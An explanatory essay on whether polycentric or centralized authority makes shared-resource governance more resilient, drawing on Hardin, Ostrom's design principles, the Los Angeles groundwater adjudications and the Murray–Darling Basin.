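# Evidence on the resilience of polycentric and centralized resource governance

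## Shared resources and who governs them

Groundwater basins, forests, irrigation canals and fishing grounds usually have many users, so somebody has to decide who may take how much. Scholars disagree about whether governance is more resilient when authority is spread over several centres or held by one body. Resilience here means the ability of a resource and its governance to absorb a shock, such as a drought or a jump in crop prices, and keep or recover their function. Resolving the disagreement would help people who manage water and forests, and perhaps those who must govern large numbers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision).

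### Why users take too much

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and where each person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread doesn't qualify because a baker can refuse to hand it over, and a radio broadcast doesn't because one person's listening leaves no less for anyone else. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, separates this definition from the question of ownership. The rights to a common-pool resource may be held by a government, a private owner, a group of users or nobody, and economists call the last case open access.

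Suppose ten farmers pump from one aquifer, an underground layer of rock that holds water. An extra unit of water is worth $100 to the farmer who pumps it. Pumping it also lowers the water table slightly, so every pump has to lift water farther, which costs each farmer $30. The farmer who pumps the unit comes out $70 ahead, but the other nine lose $270 in total, so the group is $200 worse off.

Pumping leaves a farmer $70 better off whatever the other nine do. Even if they all pump, the tenth farmer loses $200 by joining in, compared with $270 by holding back. So all ten pump, and each gains $100 but bears ten $30 shares of the cost, ending up $200 poorer than if everyone had held back.

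More generally, suppose an extra unit is worth *g* to the person who takes it and costs the *n* users a total of *L*, split equally. A self-interested user takes the unit whenever *g* is larger than *L*/*n*, but the group gains only if *g* is larger than *L*. Overuse happens when *g* is between *L*/*n* and *L*. With ten farmers and a loss of $300, that range is $30 to $300, and with a hundred farmers it would start at $3.

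The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of herdsmen who share an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all of its value, which Hardin set at +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share it. Each herdsman therefore has a reason to keep adding animals, and Hardin concluded that this ruins the pasture for everyone.

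A fine can remove the incentive to overpump. If farmers must pay $80 for each extra unit, the private gain of $70 becomes a loss of $10, and they stop pumping the extra units. But somebody has to set the fine, read the meters and collect the money. If crop prices then double, the extra unit is worth $200. A farmer who pumps it now clears $90 after the fine and the $30 share of the damage, although the group still loses $100 on every such unit. The fine no longer deters overpumping, and the aquifer will keep falling until someone with the authority to change the rule notices and does so. Much of the dispute over resilience is about who is most likely to notice and change the rule in time.

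### State control, private property and the users themselves

Hardin thought people could divide a resource into private property if they could fence it, as they can land. If it stayed public, as a national park might, an authority could ration entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. For air and flowing water, which are hard to fence, he wanted coercive laws, or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He thought the officials who would run all this were "singularly liable to corruption". The coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", which could also describe rules made by a village assembly. Yet Elinor Ostrom and colleagues recount how many scholars and policy-makers used the essay to justify central government control of all common-pool resources.

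In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that the biggest mistake in his original essay, published thirty years earlier, was omitting the word "unmanaged". He wrote that only an unmanaged commons was doomed, and that a managed one meant either socialism or private enterprise, either of which might work or fail. These two categories are too coarse to show whether it matters who makes the rules. On some common pastures in England, for example, custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. The economics site Econlib classes such a pasture as a managed commons and therefore as the logical equivalent of socialism, which puts a village custom under the same label as a state collective farm.

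Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying how people govern shared resources. She and her colleagues gathered studies of fishers, herders and irrigators and found that some had governed their own resources for generations, without a state manager or a division into private plots. Ostrom and colleagues wrote that tragedies of the commons "are real, but not inevitable". Their explanation starts with differences among users. Some never cooperate, some hold back if they can be sure that the rest are not exploiting them, and some hold back first in the hope that their neighbours will return the trust. In the aquifer example, a few farmers of this last kind can start a pattern of restraint, which can spread if there are not too many farmers who never cooperate at the outset and if everyone can see who is pumping. Goodwill alone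 often isn't enough, so somebody must also set limits, watch for breaches and punish them. Users are more likely to take on this work when they depend on the resource for their living and have some freedom to write the rules.

One of their comparisons covers the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group property and move between seasonal pastures. Russia and China imposed state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China later divided pasture among households. About three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian section had become degraded, and more than a third in the Chinese section, compared with a tenth in the Mongolian. Both of Hardin's remedies, state control and private property, therefore did worse than the herders' own institutions. But the comparison covers only three countries, which differ in more than their property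 rules, and the freedom to move herds may have mattered as much as who owned the grass.

### What makes a system polycentric

A group of herders with its own rules is a small, single centre of authority. The idea of many centres came from the study of American city government. A large metropolitan area contained many cities, counties and special districts, and reformers who called this "organized chaos" wanted to merge them into one government. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that the reformers should first find out how the existing pattern worked. They proposed regarding that pattern as a polycentric political system, one with "many centers of decision-making which are formally independent of each other". (Vincent Ostrom was Elinor Ostrom's husband and long-time collaborator.)

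People often quote only that part of the definition, but the rest is conditional. Under the full definition, whether the centres actually act independently or depend on one another is "an empirical question in particular cases". They form a system only so far as they take one another into account, which they may do by competing, by signing contracts and cooperating, or by turning to a central mechanism when they cannot settle a conflict. So the centres can form a system to a greater or lesser degree, and a polycentric system may well include a central court. In centralized governance, by contrast, one authority sets and enforces the main rules for the whole resource.

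Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, points out that the 1961 article did not make explicit how far a polycentric arrangement depends on higher-level rules that determine who may make rules. The Ostroms later added these rules to their account. In this fuller sense, polycentric governance means several formally independent decision centres that take one another into account under some shared overarching rules.

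Scholars still disagree about what else the definition should include. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, note that some writers call a system truly polycentric only if it produces effective coordination, while others treat whether it does so as a question for research. Excluding every badly coordinated case would make polycentric governance look good regardless of how it works in practice. The 1961 wording is safer because centres can take one another into account and still get a bad result.

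### One valley, six arrangements

The related terms are easier to tell apart with a single example. In a hypothetical river valley, farms upstream, a town in the middle and a fishing village at the river's mouth all need the river. The national government has a water ministry in the distant capital.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | What happens in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized governance | The ministry sets and enforces one set of limits for the whole river. | The ministry cuts everyone's allowance. |
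| Decentralization | The ministry hands powers to a valley council and can take them back. | The council makes the cuts, so far as the ministry lets it. |
| Community management | The valley's users make and police their own rules. | A meeting of users agrees on turns. |
| Co-management | The ministry and a users' association share authority. | The two negotiate a lower total, and the association divides it. |
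| Fragmented governance | An irrigation district, a town water company and a fishing cooperative each make rules and ignore the other two. | Each protects its own supply, and little water reaches the village. |
| Polycentric governance | The same three bodies make their own rules under a common water law and share their readings of the river's flow. | The town buys water from the district, and a court enforces the minimum flow that the cooperative needs. |

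The fragmented valley and the polycentric one contain the same three bodies. A chart of offices and legal powers might not distinguish the two valleys, so an observer would have to watch what the bodies do when the river falls. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, treat a polycentric arrangement and "a fragmented and uncoordinated, polycentric mess" as ends of a spectrum. They suggest asking several questions before classifying an arrangement: what each centre does and at what level, whether two centres do the same job, and, if so, whether one could take over if the other failed.

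Blomquist and Schröder expect the centres to differ from one another. A plant that treats drinking water has to work the same way every time, because a mistake could start an epidemic, while the operators of a dam can experiment a little with the level of a lake. There may be good reason to give such tasks to separate organizations. A second organization that looks wasteful in a normal year may serve as the backup in a bad one, or it may simply be wasteful. Blomquist and Schröder leave that to be settled case by case.

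Decentralization need not add any independent centres of authority, though it is easy to mistake for polycentric governance. If the ministry gives all its powers to the valley council, the farmers answer to a nearby authority instead of a distant one, and the ministry can take those powers back. Other arrangements in the table can coexist. The irrigation district may be community management at the scale of the farms and one of several centres at the scale of the valley, which is one reason studies have often confused these arrangements.

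### Ostrom's eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom's best-known result concerns the communities themselves. She had hoped to find particular rules that the successful ones shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed instead eight broader features of long-lived, self-governed institutions, which she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
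2. The rules fit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users have quick, cheap and local ways to settle disputes.
7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
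8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested Ostrom's design principles against 91 studies. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded, where there was enough information, whether each principle held and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. For every principle, the cases that fitted Ostrom's theory outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least two to one. Support for the principles was weakest among nine theoretical studies, which averaged 2.33 on a scale of one to five, while each kind of empirical study averaged 3.5 or higher.

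The results for individual principles matter more here than the average. The first six principles describe how a community runs its own affairs. The eighth, nested layers of governance, is the closest to polycentric governance, although it could also describe a strict hierarchy. It was the only principle whose link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though it was at 10 per cent. Cox and colleagues defined success as sound management over a long period. A community that lasts for generations has probably come through some droughts, but they did not measure how it coped with them or compare it with a centrally governed neighbour that faced the same ones.

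### The three main positions

Supporters of polycentric governance hold that several connected centres adapt better than one because they can try different rules, learn from one another and cover for a centre that fails. Thiel describes the belief that such systems are more resilient as widespread in environmental research. Supporters of central authority hold that only a body with power over the whole resource can impose limits in time and enforce them on users who would rather others made the cuts. Others hold that results depend less on the number of centres than on how well they coordinate and on the resource and society around them. This is close to the view of Baldwin and colleagues, who write that polycentric governance "is not a panacea". Their review also explains why the disagreement has lasted, since most of the studies they examined covered two years or less, which is rarely long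 enough to see a regime take a shock and recover.

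## The case for many centres of authority, and the Los Angeles groundwater basins

Supporters of polycentric governance expect it to cope well with shocks because it allows parallel trials, provides backups and lets rules fit local conditions. Much of this thinking grew out of studies of the groundwater basins under Los Angeles. Elinor Ostrom studied one of them for her doctorate in the 1960s, and her student William Blomquist later compared it with the neighbouring basins.

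### Local fit, parallel trials and redundancy

Suppose a state orders every groundwater basin to cut its pumping by a quarter. One basin pumps 100 units a year and gets 90 back from rain and rivers, so the order leaves 15 units unused. Another pumps 100 and gets back only 50, so it still loses 25 units a year after the cut. A separate authority for each basin could set the cut that basin needs. Langridge and Ansell (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Institutions to Govern the Groundwater Commons in California*, describe this tailoring as a chief advantage of polycentric systems, because each district can draw on what local users know.

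Parallel trials help when nobody knows which rule will work. If any one design has a 20 per cent chance of success, a state that imposes a single design everywhere has an 80 per cent chance of failure. If five basins try different designs, and the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). The other basins can then copy it, if they learn of it and the law allows it, though some will have lived with a bad rule in the meantime. Blomquist (1992), in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, accepts that drawback for the sake of a system that "sets several minds to work on problems in several places".

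A central agency could also set a different limit for each basin and run its own trials. Blomquist doubts it could do this well. He thinks no statewide programme could accommodate the differences among basins, and that a "comprehensive" one rests on the assumption that people already know everything about managing groundwater. This is partly an empirical claim about what agencies can learn, and it may be truer of some agencies than others.

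Redundancy is easier to put into numbers. Suppose five centres can each supply a town with water, any one of them is enough, and each fails in a given year with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which is once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that a fifth of each centre's failures come from one cause that hits all of them, such as a drought on a river they share. That cause strikes with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which leaves each centre a 0.08 chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance of losing all five becomes roughly

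0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08⁵ ≈ 0.02,

or once in 50 years. The shared cause has made total failure about 2,000 times as likely. A sixth or a tenth centre would hardly help, because the figure cannot fall below 0.02 while the shared cause remains. The benefit of redundancy therefore rests on independent failure, which five offices do not have if they all depend on the same river, the same budget or the same faulty forecast.

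The calculation also holds only if one surviving centre can do the whole job. Some jobs fail if any centre fails, as when five towns each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall. The chance that at least one town fails is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single body that is just as reliable. So extra centres can make a system safer or more fragile, depending on whether they can replace one another or are all needed.

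### Seawater in West Basin

West Basin lies under the coastal towns south-west of Los Angeles and is the last of three connected basins. Groundwater moves slowly from the San Gabriel Valley into Central Basin and then into West Basin, which borders the Pacific. In *Public Entrepreneurship*, Ostrom (1965) followed what the basin's water users did between 1945 and the early 1960s.

Pumping began to exceed the natural supply in the 1930s. It rose from about 52,000 acre-feet in 1941 to more than 75,000 in 1945, while less than 30,000 acre-feet of fresh water flowed in each year. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Seawater began to seep in once the water table near the coast had fallen below sea level. About 400,000 acre-feet of salt water entered between 1932 and 1945, and by the mid-1940s the well water in some places was salty enough to kill school lawns.

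About 310 enterprises were pumping from the basin, and ten oil companies took 36 per cent of the total, though nobody knew at the time what the total was. The companies and towns saw one another as competitors, so they kept quiet about the falling levels in their own wells and raced to build up the strongest legal claim in case someone challenged their pumping. The county flood control district and a state water agency both warned of the salt, but neither had the power to stop it.

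In 1945 the main pumpers founded the West Basin Water Association to share information and argue about remedies. Many members wanted another source of water before they would pump less. The most likely seller was the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a wholesaler that Los Angeles and other cities had created in 1928 to bring in water from the Colorado River. It was selling less than 3 per cent of the water it claimed and wanted more customers. But joining it meant higher property taxes, and voters rejected a plan to bring in the whole basin because inland towns still had good wells. The beach towns formed a smaller district in 1947 and received their first Colorado River water in 1949. All the inland towns had joined it by 1953.

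### A lawsuit as a forum for bargaining

Two water companies and the city of Torrance sued the basin's other known pumpers in October 1945. They wanted a settlement rather than a ruling for one side. Their model was the Raymond Basin, around Pasadena, where a similar suit had pushed the pumpers to negotiate an agreement that the court then made binding.

The Raymond Basin judgment of 1945 introduced a doctrine called mutual prescription. In property law, prescription means gaining a right to something by openly using it against the owner's interests for long enough. In an overdrawn basin, every pumper has been taking water at the others' expense, so each can be said to have gained a right against the rest. The court therefore gave all the pumpers equal priority and cut them by the same proportion. If a city, a refinery and a farm have been pumping 4,000, 3,000 and 1,000 acre-feet and the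 total must fall from 8,000 to 6,000, each keeps three-quarters of its amount, or 3,000, 2,250 and 750 acre-feet.

The traditional rules could have produced a much more lopsided result. As Langridge and Ansell describe them, landowners who pump for use on their own land come first, and those who take water elsewhere, mostly cities, may take only what the landowners do not need. Inglewood had opposed buying Colorado River water because its lawyers thought they could prove a superior right to the basin. After the California Supreme Court upheld equal treatment in the Raymond case, the city gave up on proving that right and joined the water district in 1952.

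The West Basin court asked the state's water engineers to act as referee and establish the facts. In 1952 they recommended that pumpers take no more than the "safe yield", the amount the basin could supply year after year, which they estimated at 30,000 acre-feet. Pumping had by then reached 90,000 acre-feet, so it would have to fall by two-thirds. Most of the large pumpers refused. After three years of negotiation, 46 of them, who accounted for over three-quarters of the pumping, agreed in 1955 to cut by 25 per cent. Those who found it hard to switch to imported water could buy unused allowances from the others through an exchange pool.

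A pumper who cut back alone would have left water for its neighbours to take. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985) explain in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* that the deal avoided this problem by binding nobody until enough others had signed, a threshold they give as 80 per cent. The state engineers stayed on as watermaster, the official who measures what everyone pumps and reports to the court. Groundwater levels rose by five to ten feet across most of the basin within a year.

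The city of Hawthorne stayed out of the agreement. Its officials thought that a town's need for water should come before industry's, and by 1959–60 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than the agreement would have allowed. The water table under Hawthorne sank 30 to 40 feet below that of the surrounding area, which drew seawater towards the city through its neighbours' wells. Standard Oil, whose wells lay between Hawthorne and the sea, had already cut its pumping sharply because it feared salt contamination. As in the sea-wall problem, one defector could do harm that dozens of cooperators could not undo.

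The final judgment came in August 1961, almost sixteen years after the suit began. It gave 99 parties rights to pump a total of 64,000 acre-feet a year, which they could sell or lease, and it bound Hawthorne, which appealed and lost. The case had almost collapsed twice, once because of a legal deadline for bringing it to trial and once because the judge discovered he owned shares in one of the companies. Pumping rose by about a fifth between 1945 and 1952. Bargaining produced a settlement that nearly everyone accepted, but it took ten years to achieve the first cut in pumping.

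### The pump tax and the barrier

The cuts slowed the seawater but did not stop it. Engineers proposed injecting fresh water into a line of wells along the coast to build up an underground ridge that would hold back the sea. After a small test by the county, the state provided $750,000 in 1951 for a trial along one mile of coast. By the end of 1953 the trial had succeeded, and most of the injected water was flowing inland to refill the basin.

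A full barrier would cost about $5 million to build and at least $800,000 a year to run. Private water companies thought landowners should pay through property taxes, many cities wanted a charge on pumping, and others wanted the state to pay. No existing body had the right boundaries and powers. A committee of water managers drafted a law that allowed areas to create water replenishment districts, and the state legislature passed it in 1955. In November 1959 voters created one for West and Central Basins together. It charged pumpers $3.19 for each acre-foot in 1960–61 and $6.63 two years later. The district used the money to buy water to inject at the coast and to spread on gravel beds inland, where it could soak into the ground.

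Property owners still paid for building the barrier, through a separate county tax. Ostrom criticized this split at length because it gave pumpers good reason to take their full entitlement of groundwater and to favour expensive schemes for replacing it. Pumping an acre-foot cost about $10, and the pump tax would rise to roughly $12 once all the barriers were running, so groundwater would cost about $22. Imported water cost $30 even before the property taxes that paid for the aqueduct. Ostrom calculated that deeper cuts in pumping, with more modest replenishment, would have protected the basins equally well for about $2.5 million a year less.

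The agencies each had a reason to prefer the more expensive plan. The flood control district needed large construction projects to keep operating. Metropolitan wanted buyers, partly because a record of heavy use would strengthen its claim to Colorado River water. The replenishment district could tell voters that it levied hardly any property tax, because other agencies paid those costs. Since the work was divided among many agencies, the people who decided how to spend the money did not see the full cost.

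The 64,000 acre-feet in the final judgment was also still more than double the safe yield that the engineers had first recommended. Blomquist and Ostrom later wrote that the basin had cut its pumping to the safe yield, but Ostrom's earlier figures contradict this. *The Local Groundwater Economy in Los Angeles County, California* (Blomquist 1994) gives a better account. Raising West Basin's water table enough to keep out seawater would have stopped water from flowing in from Central Basin, where levels were also low. With the barrier in place, West Basin could deliberately run a deficit and draw in more water from Central Basin. This worked only as long as somebody kept operating the barrier and supplying replenishment water.

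### The Long Beach Judgment

Central Basin in turn depended on water flowing in from the San Gabriel Valley. In May 1959 Long Beach, with Compton and Central Basin's municipal water district, sued the valley's largest pumpers. They modelled the suit on one that Orange County had brought in 1951 against cities upstream. To save time they named only 25 of about 100 known pumpers as defendants, and later added three.

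Each side sent five negotiators and hired its own engineers, who pooled their data in a joint survey so that everyone could argue from the same figures. After fifteen sessions, the two sides agreed on principles in September 1961. The upper area would guarantee the lower area its historical average supply, adjusted each year by a ten-year average of rainfall in the valley. If natural flows fell short of the guarantee, the upper area would make up the difference from other sources. Historical flows had averaged about 100,000 acre-feet a year, and when Ostrom wrote, the negotiators were settling on 95,000.

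The court adopted the formula in the Long Beach Judgment of 1965, which a three-member board representing both areas oversees. The rainfall adjustment matters for resilience because it settles in advance how the two areas share the losses from a drought, so neither has to sue again each time one occurs. In a run of dry years the guarantee shrinks, so the lower area bears some of the loss, but it shrinks slowly, and the upper area must plan for the gap. The judgment also let the valley's pumpers decide among themselves how to meet their obligation, and they divided up their pumping rights in 1973.

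The basins were formally independent but coordinated a good deal informally. Their three water associations all employed the same executive secretary, Carl Fossette, who carried information between them.

### Blomquist's eight basins

Blomquist (1992) compared these basins with others in southern California and found that the eight basins differed widely in how they limited pumping.

| Basin | Court judgment on pumping | Arrangement in 1992 |
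|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 1945 | Pumpers hold fixed, tradable rights that add up to the safe yield. |
| West | 1961 | Pumpers hold fixed, tradable rights and pay a tax for replenishment and the barrier. |
| Central | 1965 | Pumpers hold the same kind of rights and pay the same district's tax. |
| Main San Gabriel | 1973 | Pumpers hold shares of a yield that a nine-member board sets each year. |
| Chino | 1978 | Farmers, other landowners and water suppliers have separate pools with different rights. |
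| Upper Los Angeles River | 1979 | The parties divide the water and cannot trade their rights. |
| Orange County | None | One district taxes pumping and replaces the excess with imported water. |
| Mojave | None | An attempt to settle rights in court has failed. |

He scored the seven managed basins, leaving out the Mojave, on seven criteria: compliance, effectiveness, the cost of management, efficient use of the water, the match between who pays and who benefits, the fairness of pumping rights, and adaptability. All seven had halted the depletion of their water supplies. Compliance was so high that no basin had punished any user for breaking the rules, even where the rules were almost fifty years old. All seven had also adapted to changed conditions.

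These scores need careful interpretation. Langridge and Ansell observe that compliance was good in part because large users often wrote the rules, and people find it easier to obey limits they set themselves. West Basin's generous total is an example. Blomquist also had no state-managed basin to compare with the seven, and the choice of mostly successful cases is another problem.

His evidence on learning is stronger. Pumpers in other basins copied the Raymond settlement and adapted it. Those in West Basin had needed almost a decade to agree on their first cuts, but those in Central Basin, using a similar agreement, needed nine months, and the signatories reduced their pumping by 21 per cent in the first year. Orange County pioneered the use of a pump tax to pay for replenishment, and later built a barrier based on a modified version of the design used further up the coast. A single statewide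 programme might have spread these ideas faster, but its officials would first have had to devise them.

In 1959 a water agency formed in the Mojave, a desert river system north-east of Los Angeles, to obtain water from a state aqueduct due in 1972. Before the water came, the agency's board and a group of upstream pumpers, along with lawyers and engineers, tried to copy the mutual prescription settlements used in other basins. The attempt failed after ten years and left the pumpers hostile to one another. Blomquist traces most of the failures in the region to people who imposed a ready-made formula or moved ahead before users agreed that they had a problem. Users in each basin therefore still have to find out whether a solution that worked in a neighbouring basin suits them.

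Copying also made the basins less independent of one another. By 1975, several relied on the legal doctrine of mutual prescription. That year, the California Supreme Court overturned a ruling that had applied it to the Upper Los Angeles River area. The older judgments survived, but the decision cast serious doubt on the doctrine, and Chino's pumpers had to devise a much more complicated settlement. Learning from other basins can therefore reduce redundancy, because a flaw in a shared approach can harm many basins at once.

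Small pumpers fared less well. By 1963 only 77 of West Basin's 310 water enterprises were left, which Ostrom attributes mostly to mergers among water suppliers and the disappearance of farms. Blomquist thinks that going to court over water rights drove out many small pumpers across the region, but that nobody can say how many because urban growth was displacing farmers at the same time. Orange County, which never went to court over its own pumpers' rights, kept the most pumpers, but its small pumpers have no rights to sell if they want to leave.

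Orange County is also the closest the study comes to testing one authority against several. A single district with the power to tax has managed the basin since 1933 without capping anyone's pumping, and it halted depletion, as the other basins did. Its management cost more per acre-foot than any other basin's, probably in part because it had to buy water to replace whatever its users overdrew. The district's success is not evidence for control by the state government, because the district is a local body and had to go to court to secure its share of the Santa Ana River from users upstream.

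### Imported water, state courts and enabling laws

West Basin's users cut their pumping from 90,000 acre-feet in 1952 to about 59,000 in 1963. But their total water use rose from 126,000 acre-feet in 1944–45 to 255,000 in 1963, because they were importing 196,000 acre-feet a year. They had solved a hard problem of sharing costs, but they never had to reduce their total water use. Much of their demand had shifted to the Colorado River, hundreds of miles away.

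In a 2016 talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *The role of adjudications in groundwater governance and management* (2017), Blomquist too gave imported water a central role, calling it the "trigger" of the court settlements. Everyone wanted to keep pumping cheap local water and leave others to pay for expensive imported water, so sharing the cost meant limiting and taxing pumping. California WaterBlog's *Evaluating California's Adjudicated Groundwater Basins in the SGMA Era* (2016) similarly says that many basins were adjudicated to support further growth with imported water, as well as to reduce overdraft. Relying on the same source also creates a shared risk, because if a long drought on the Colorado cut Metropolitan's deliveries, every basin that relied on them for replenishment would be affected at once.

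The state played just as large a part. Its engineers supplied the figures that the pumpers bargained over, and its legislature paid for the trial barrier and authorized the replenishment district. Its courts dealt with Hawthorne, which had held out through six years of voluntary restraint by the other pumpers. State officials had also warned that the state would start its own programme if local areas did not manage their basins efficiently. Ostrom thought local leaders might use the threat of a state takeover to move their neighbours towards a better plan.

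Defenders of polycentric governance reply that none of this counts against them, because state engineers and a regional wholesaler are also centres of authority, and a central court can be part of a polycentric system. Blomquist and Ostrom describe West Basin's solution as neither purely private nor imposed from outside. The basin's users chose what to ask of public institutions, and their ability to use, create and change those institutions was critical to their success.

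In Blomquist's later account of how the system runs, the replenishment district had a staff of three and shared an office with another agency. It taxed pumpers to buy imported water through the municipal water districts and treated wastewater from the county's sanitation districts. The county's public works department spread the water on the gravel beds and operated the barrier. Most of this was a division of labour, with each task going to a body of suitable size and experience.

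This is a fair answer to the claim that the users did it alone or that the state did it for them. But it weakens the case as evidence for redundancy. Ostrom noted that no other agency could build the barriers or run the spreading grounds unless the replenishment district took on the work itself. The agencies depended on each other more than they could replace each other. The redundancy was in the sources of water, since treated wastewater could replace some of the water from the Colorado River.

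The reply also makes the general claim harder to test. If a strong state court counts in favour of polycentric governance whenever it helps, the Los Angeles case can show that local bargaining can work when higher authorities supply facts, money and enforcement, but not that many centres do better than one. Comparisons with other regimes provide better evidence on that question, and Langridge and Ansell summarize two. Skurray (2015) found better compliance in Central Basin than in a state-regulated basin in Western Australia. Endo (2015) compared Orange County with a nationally subsidized system around Tokyo and found advantages and drawbacks in both.

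### The basins and the Mojave since then

Imported water has become harder to get, which has tested the arrangements in a way that the 1950s did not. In his 2016 talk, Blomquist said that revenue from pumping charges was paying for other sources, such as treated wastewater and captured stormwater. Newer settlements let the permitted yield vary from year to year instead of fixing it once, and the watermasters, who used to do little more than keep accounts, now often make policy. Courts have reopened some of the older judgments to take account of new information, and changes in one basin have prompted changes in others. This is good evidence of adaptive capacity, the ability to change the rules when conditions change, though it comes from a scholar who has long admired these institutions.

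Other researchers are more guarded. According to Langridge and Ansell, Porse and colleagues (2015) concluded that the court settlements had helped Los Angeles institutions to adapt, but that access to imported water had made this easier. Steed (2011) found that four of the basins varied in how well they responded to change. A wider survey of California's court-managed basins (Langridge and colleagues, 2016) found that the judgments seldom dealt with environmental needs or with the overdraft that had built up before them.

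Blomquist himself listed several questions the basins had not settled, including who may store water underground and who owns the newer supplies. The settlements treat pumpers as the parties with rights, so other residents have had much less say. This fits awkwardly with California's 2014 groundwater law, which takes a broader view of who has a stake in a basin.

Langridge and Ansell's own comparison of two basins on California's central coast, with similar land use and populations, suggests that neither a court settlement nor a special district is enough by itself. In Santa Paula, which relies on a court settlement, rights were clearer, but the managers dealt less with outside agencies, which limited their strategies. The special district in the Pajaro Valley had a broader mission and worked with more partners, but its groundwater levels were still declining. Both basins were managed within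 the same polycentric state, so having many centres of authority nearby did not guarantee a sustainable basin.

The Mojave eventually got a settlement. The city of Barstow and a water company sued upstream pumpers in 1990, and a court approved a basin-wide judgment in 1996. In 2000 the California Supreme Court upheld the judgment for the parties who had agreed to it, but ruled that the trial court could not simply set aside the senior rights of farmers who had not. Anyone seeking equal cuts across a basin must now persuade its senior landowners to agree or prove that they have lost their priority. The agreement West Basin's pumpers reached in the 1950s would therefore be harder to impose on a holdout today.

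## The case for central authority, and its return in Australia and California

West Basin's pumpers took ten years to agree on their first cut, and they needed a state court to bind the one city that stayed out. Supporters of central authority regard such delays as normal when management relies on agreement. They argue that a body with power over a whole river or aquifer can take into account harm that local bodies ignore, measure use more cheaply, impose a binding limit on total use, and act in a crisis before everyone has consented. Australia and California both gave higher governments more power over water after severe droughts, so their experience is a good test of these arguments.

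### What one authority could do better

Suppose two irrigation districts share a river. The upstream district can earn $50 by diverting one more unit of water, but this costs the downstream district $80. The upstream council answers only to upstream farmers, so it takes the water, and the valley as a whole loses $30. The council could follow all of Ostrom's design principles for running its own affairs and still take the water, because the downstream farmers it harms have no vote on it. The ten farmers around the aquifer had the same problem, but here it arises between districts instead of between individual farmers.

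An authority over both districts would compare the $50 with the $80 and leave the water in the river. The districts could get the same result by bargaining, since any payment between $50 and $80 leaves both better off. Bargaining works if the law is clear about who owns the water and the downstream district can check that it arrives. It gets harder with more parties. If five downstream districts lose $16 each, none will pay $50 alone, and each would rather the other four paid. The case for a single authority is therefore strongest on long rivers with many users and unclear rights.

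Limits set separately can also add up to more than a resource can supply. Suppose a river can spare 100 units of water a year and three states each cap their farmers at 40. Together they allow 120, so the states must cut 20 units, and each would prefer that the other two did it. Governments have used similar reasoning to justify national fishing quotas and central policing of deforestation.

The states may take a long time to agree on the cut if all of them must approve it. Suppose there are six governments, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of approving in a given year. The chance that all six approve is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so a single body that is just as willing is about three times as likely to act that year. The opposite was true of the parallel trials, where only one of the five had to succeed.

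Measurement is the simplest case. River gauges, satellite images and a computer model of an aquifer might cost $2 million a year whether one district uses them or ten. If ten districts each bought their own, they would spend $20 million and might argue about whose figures were right. But districts can share a measuring service and still govern themselves separately. West Basin's pumpers relied on figures from state engineers while writing most of their own rules.

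These arguments support having a body that covers the whole resource set the total that may be taken, measure use and settle disputes across borders. They give much weaker support for letting it decide what each farm may take. They also assume that a central authority will count everyone's losses equally, but its ministers need votes and may favor upstream users if most voters live upstream.

### The Murray–Darling under the states

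The Murray–Darling Basin covers a seventh of Australia. According to the Wentworth Group's *Blueprint for the next Murray Darling Basin plan* (2026), the basin accounts for 40 per cent of the country's irrigated farm production and supplies household water to more than 2.4 million people. Its rivers rise in Queensland, New South Wales and Victoria and reach the sea in South Australia, which makes South Australia the downstream district.

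Australia's constitution left most control of water to the states, and each licensed its own irrigators. In 1914 New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and the federal government agreed on how to share the Murray, and later agreements added Queensland and the rest of the basin. Each government had a veto over major decisions. In 1995 they capped diversions at roughly the 1993–94 level, which slowed the growth in use but left diversions at a level that was already high.

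Some states had been more cautious than others. The South Australian Government (2026), in a submission on the future of the basin, points out that it first capped entitlements on its part of the Murray in 1969. It accuses New South Wales and Victoria of over-allocation, or granting rights to more water than the rivers could sustain. South Australia has an interest in saying this, but the federal agency that now oversees the basin also says there was "broad acceptance that we were taking too much" by the time of reform.

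South Australia's submission describes the last years of the Millennium Drought (1997 to 2010) near the river's mouth. Water in the Lower Lakes retreated hundreds of metres from the banks, out of reach of the irrigation pumps. The exposed soil produced sulphuric acid and released toxic metals. Below the lowest lock, the river became too salty for livestock, irrigation or household use. The threat to Adelaide's water supply led to the construction of a desalination plant.

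A drought this long would have done serious damage under any governance regime, so the states were not responsible for all of it. South Australia claims that decades of over-allocation, and the failure to manage the river as a whole, made the damage worse. The pattern fits the two-district example, since people at the end of the river had no say over the licences that upstream states issued.

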